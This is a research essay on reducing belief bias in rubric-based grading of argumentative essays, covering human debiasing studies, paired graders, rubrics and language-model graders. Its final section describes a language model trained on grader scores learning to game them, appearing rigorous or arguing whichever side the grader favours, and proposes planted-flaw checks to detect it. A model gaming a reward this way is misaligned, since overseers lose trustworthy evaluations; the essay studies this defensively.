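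Caravona, Macchi and colleagues, in *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, say that attempts to reduce the bias have often failed and that the successes have not replicated. They changed how the task conveys what people are supposed to do, and report much better accuracy. The result is promising but, given that history, also needs replication.

Supposing a disputed premise is true may be especially hard. In experiments with if-then statements, people drew fewer inferences from statements they disbelieved, and telling them to assume the statements were true did not reduce the effect. The grader who rejects premise 2 may therefore struggle to suppose it is true when she marks the step to the duty to donate, even if she tries.

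A mark may also show bias when the comment beside it does not. In *Effects of training and instruction on analytic and belief-based reasoning processes* (2009), people learned that large samples are more reliable than small ones (the law of large numbers), then judged everyday arguments. Belief bias disappeared when they justified their judgements in writing but remained when they used rating scales. A separate instruction to reason without regard to context didn't help.

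A teacher's mark is a rating, so asking her to add comments may not be enough. Basing the marks on the comments would be safer. The scheme could require her to name a fault for each mark she deducts from an inference, and let a second reader restore the mark if the fault isn't there. This won't work as well for premise 2, where "I know a better explanation of the pond case" is a real criticism whose weight depends on the teacher's other beliefs.

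Instructions to ignore an answer's stance may not work for model graders either. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, adapted a model's advice to users with different values. A second model, GPT-4o, rated how well the reasoning supported each recommendation from 1 to 5, with instructions not to reward or penalise the stance. When they adapted the advice through prompting alone, advice that prioritised personal goals such as achievement scored 3.68, while advice that prioritised social values such as care for others scored 3.86.

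Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the judge was penalising the values. In their comparison, people using the same scale rated the most heavily adapted advice an average of 0.22 points lower than ordinary advice, while the judge rated it 0.56 points lower. But the adapted advice may have been worse argued, since personal values were also harder for the model to express. The human ratings are also a weak standard, because agreement between people was only 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

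### Hiding the conclusion

Graders can't be influenced by a conclusion they haven't seen, so an organiser could replace the subject matter with letters. The last step of the donation essay would then read: "We ought to do X. So whoever does not do X is as blameworthy as someone who does Y." A grader who doesn't know that X is donating can still see that the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

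This works only for faults that don't depend on the subject matter. To judge whether the pond case supports premise 2, a grader has to know the content of both, and anyone who reads premise 2 in full can guess the essay's conclusion.

The closest evidence comes from Mahoney's reviewers. Those who saw no results rated the method about midway between those who saw welcome results and those who saw unwelcome ones, so hiding the results seems to remove their influence in both directions. But unlike a method section, most paragraphs of an essay are hard to judge without knowing what they are for. Hiding the conclusion is therefore probably most useful for checking a few inferences after a grader has marked the whole essay normally.

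### Considering the opposite

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) thought that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They ran one experiment on how people take in new evidence on social issues and another on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. They prompted people to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by making the opposite possibility more noticeable in the materials. In both experiments, this corrected the bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

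A grader could apply the idea by asking, before she settles each mark, whether she would have given the same mark if an equally strong step had led to the opposite conclusion. This is more specific than an instruction to be fair. For example, the accepting grader could compare the step to equal blame with the step from "no duty" to "no praise" in the matched essay.

But the remedy might work by making people less decisive. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two possible mechanisms. People may split the difference between two possibilities, or they may feel less certain and choose the middle of the scale. Suppose a grader moves every mark halfway towards 70. Her 78 and 66 become 74 and 68, which halves the agreement effect. But two essays on the same side that deserve 90 and 50 now get 80 and 60, so she has also halved the gap between good and bad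 essays. A department trying this remedy should check that it reduces the agreement effect more than the gap between good and bad essays.

Considering the opposite may not affect all criteria equally. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* tested it on people who rated suppliers after seeing a high starting figure, which tends to pull later ratings upwards. It lowered the average rating for cost from 6.21 to 5.75, but the rating for service fell only from 5.30 to 5.09, which could be due to chance. A grader might likewise correct her marks for premise 2 but leave the other rows unchanged.

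### Pairing graders and discussing the marks

If one grader from each side marks every essay, averaging their marks removes the agreement effect as long as the two are equally biased. In the matched design, both essays then average 71. Averaging also reduces the effect of ordinary disagreement, since a standard deviation of 5 for one grader becomes about 3.5 for the average of two.

If one grader is more biased than the other, the average can be wrong with no visible sign of the error. In the case where the essay for the duty deserved 6 marks more, the two essays still tied at 71 because the more biased grader cancelled out the difference in quality. Pairing also doubles the work and needs graders on both sides. Finding them is feasible for Newcomb's problem, but a department may have nobody who is sceptical about the external world. Two graders who disagree about the duty to donate may also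 share an assumption about aid agencies that neither thinks to question.

Discussion can reveal such assumptions if the graders mark the essay independently first. Discussion roughly halved the largest differences among Cooper and colleagues' raters, and it helps most when one grader has misread the text or missed a flaw. But a confident colleague can talk a grader out of a sound mark. The graders should keep a record of their first marks and change a mark only for a reason they can write down. The department can then calculate the agreement effect before and after the discussion. If the effect falls and both graders still catch the planted flaws, the discussion has probably helped.

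Markers can also discuss practice essays together and then mark the real ones alone. Four graduate students working with Peczuh and colleagues independently marked ten essays on six criteria, discussed their disagreements for an hour while the team revised the rubric, and marked ten more. Their agreement on the second set ranged from 0.57 to 1.00 (perfect agreement). It was lowest for distinguishing facts from opinions, mostly because the markers couldn't see the pupils' sources. It was perfect for combining several sources, but 91 per cent of the essays that the project later marked cited at most one source, so there was usually little to disagree about.

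These figures are imprecise because they come from ten essays. They measure general agreement, and the study did not record whether markers agreed with the pupils' conclusions. But they suggest that some disagreement comes from missing information, which a scheme can supply in advance.

### Detailed rubrics and halo effects

The best experiment on whether a detailed rubric reduces bias is Quinn (2020), *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation*, in which 1,549 American teachers marked a short piece about a child's weekend. The two versions differed only in the brother's name, Dashawn or Connor, which suggested that the writer was Black or white. On a vague scale from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", about 30 per cent of teachers put the Dashawn version at grade level or above, compared with 35 per cent for the Connor version. On a rubric that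 asked how well the writer recounted an event, about 37 per cent gave each version one of the top two ratings.

Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, Quinn's account of the experiment, acknowledges several limits. The vague scale had seven points and the rubric four, which may have affected how much bias appeared. The teachers did not know the child, had no time limit and marked a very simple piece. They also always used the rubric second, so practice on the vague scale could have influenced how they applied the rubric.

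A grader's view of an essay's conclusion is harder to set aside than the brother's name in Quinn's study. The name had nothing to do with how well the child recounted an event, so a teacher who looked only at the criterion would ignore it, but a grader can't ignore her beliefs about ethics when she decides how well an essay supports premise 2. Quinn's result therefore gives more reason to expect a benefit for the rows about inferences, where the grader has something definite to check, than for the row about premise 2.

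Detailed rubrics are also open to halo effects. Mahoney's reviewers rated the method and the data separately, but the two ratings rose and fell together. If the grader who rejects premise 2 let her dislike of it affect other rows, and gave 14 marks each to the step to the duty to donate and the objections, her total would fall from 64 to 54. The student would lose 10 marks for a disagreement that already had its own row.

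Correlated marks don't prove a halo effect, because good writers tend to do many things well and criteria can depend on each other. In Peczuh and colleagues' rubric, for example, a pupil needed a clear conclusion before she could get credit for linking evidence to it. A better test is to change one part of an essay and see whether the marks for other parts change. An organiser could give one group of graders an essay that fully defends premise 2, and another group the same essay with premise 2 merely asserted. The second group's mark for premise 2 should be lower, but its mark for the step to the duty to donate should stay at 20. If the mark for that step also falls, the graders are letting one judgement influence another.

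Organisers can also make a halo effect less likely by having one grader mark the inferences in every essay and another the premises, or by having one grader mark the same row in all the essays before starting the next row. Peczuh and colleagues had GPT-5 score one criterion at a time, which stops its score on one from influencing the next. They did not compare this with asking for all six scores at once, so it is unclear how much this helps. GPT-5's agreement with the human markers was modest, at 0.49 without examples and 0.54 with them.

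Scoring parts can make a model somewhat more accurate, though the evidence isn't about bias. In *When Rubrics Change*, Ashok Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on some of the same criteria and tested it on new essays and a criterion it had not seen. Some versions also scored six general traits, such as how clearly an essay states its position and how well it responds to other viewpoints. None of these traits depends on which position the essay takes. Scoring them raised the model's average F1 across the rubric's five levels from 0.35 to 0.40, where 1 is perfect. When the model also wrote an observation about each trait, its average F1 fell to 0.33. Another language model generated the trait scores used for training, and no person had checked them.

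### Tidy arguments for absurd claims

A critic might say that a scheme which ignores conclusions gives nonsense too many marks. A student whose argument is valid and well organised, but whose main premise is hopeless, would still score 70 out of 100 if she got nothing for that premise and full marks for everything else.

The low premise mark does reflect the essay's flaw, since a valid argument for an absurd conclusion must have at least one false premise. Zeno's arguments against motion would score well under this scheme, and a teacher would be right to praise a student who came up with them. But a reader deciding whether to believe the conclusion should go by the weakest part that the argument depends on, as under the minimum rule, rather than by the sum.

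A department could also fail any essay with a very low mark for its main premise. That would let the grader's view affect the result again, because the grader who rejects premise 2 could then fail the donation essay over it. The rule would be fairer if it applied only when graders on both sides agreed that the student had given no reason for the premise an undecided reader could take seriously.

### Safe premises and trivial conclusions

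Students might also learn to avoid claims that someone could dispute. For example, an essay could argue that suffering is bad, that some donations prevent suffering, and that some donations therefore do some good. Nobody would dispute its premises or inference, but the reader would learn almost nothing from it.

A scheme can prevent this by fixing the question and giving marks only for steps that help to answer it, much as the Mathematical Olympiad gives no marks for correct algebra that doesn't advance a proof. If the question is whether we ought to donate, the essay about doing some good can't earn the 30 marks for a principle about duty, because it doesn't contain one.

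Weaker premises are sometimes better, though. Singer also offered a milder principle, on which we must prevent something very bad if we can do so without giving up anything morally significant. A student who shows that this principle is enough to establish a duty to donate has improved the argument and should get credit. Graders could ask whether people on both sides would learn something if the conclusion were true. Answering this still takes judgement, but two graders who disagree about the duty to donate may well agree on whether a conclusion matters to their dispute.

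### Originality

An original essay may not fit rubric rows that examiners wrote for familiar arguments. The student might question whether blame is a useful idea at all, or find a comparison that changes how both graders see the pond case. An examiner following a checklist could miss what is best about her essay.

Graders can partly limit the effect of their views by building the reconstruction from each essay, not from a model answer, and by fixing only the kinds of mark in advance. They could also set aside perhaps 10 marks for insight. These marks would be the least protected from their opinions, because people may find an idea more insightful when it supports their side. A department could use the matched design to measure the agreement effect on these marks too, then keep them if the effect is small and otherwise use opposed pairs of graders.

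### Training a model on the scores

The objections are more serious if the scores become a reward for training a language model, since a model can try far more ways of gaining marks than a student can. It might learn to number its premises, qualify every claim and raise objections it can easily answer. One trait Ashok Kumar and colleagues use is how clearly an essay explains why its evidence supports its main point. A model could score well on that by clearly explaining a bad reason.

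A small agreement effect could also have a large effect on a model trained on the grades. If a grader gives essays for the duty to donate 1 mark more than equally good essays against it, a student who argues against the duty loses 1 mark. A model that can choose its side could gain that mark by arguing for the duty, and training could push it to do so whenever the question comes up. Developers can reduce this risk by assigning the side in advance and comparing each essay only with others on the same side, but the model would still learn from the scores which reasons the grader prefers.

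Developers can insert a bad step into some of the model's essays, keep those essays out of training, and check whether the grader still catches the planted flaws as the model's essays become more polished. If scores keep rising while the grader catches fewer flaws, the model is probably learning to look rigorous. Experts should also mark a sample of the essays without seeing the model grader's scores. Neither check will reveal a flaw that no expert can locate, as in the obfuscated arguments problem, so developers should also limit the number of steps in an essay.
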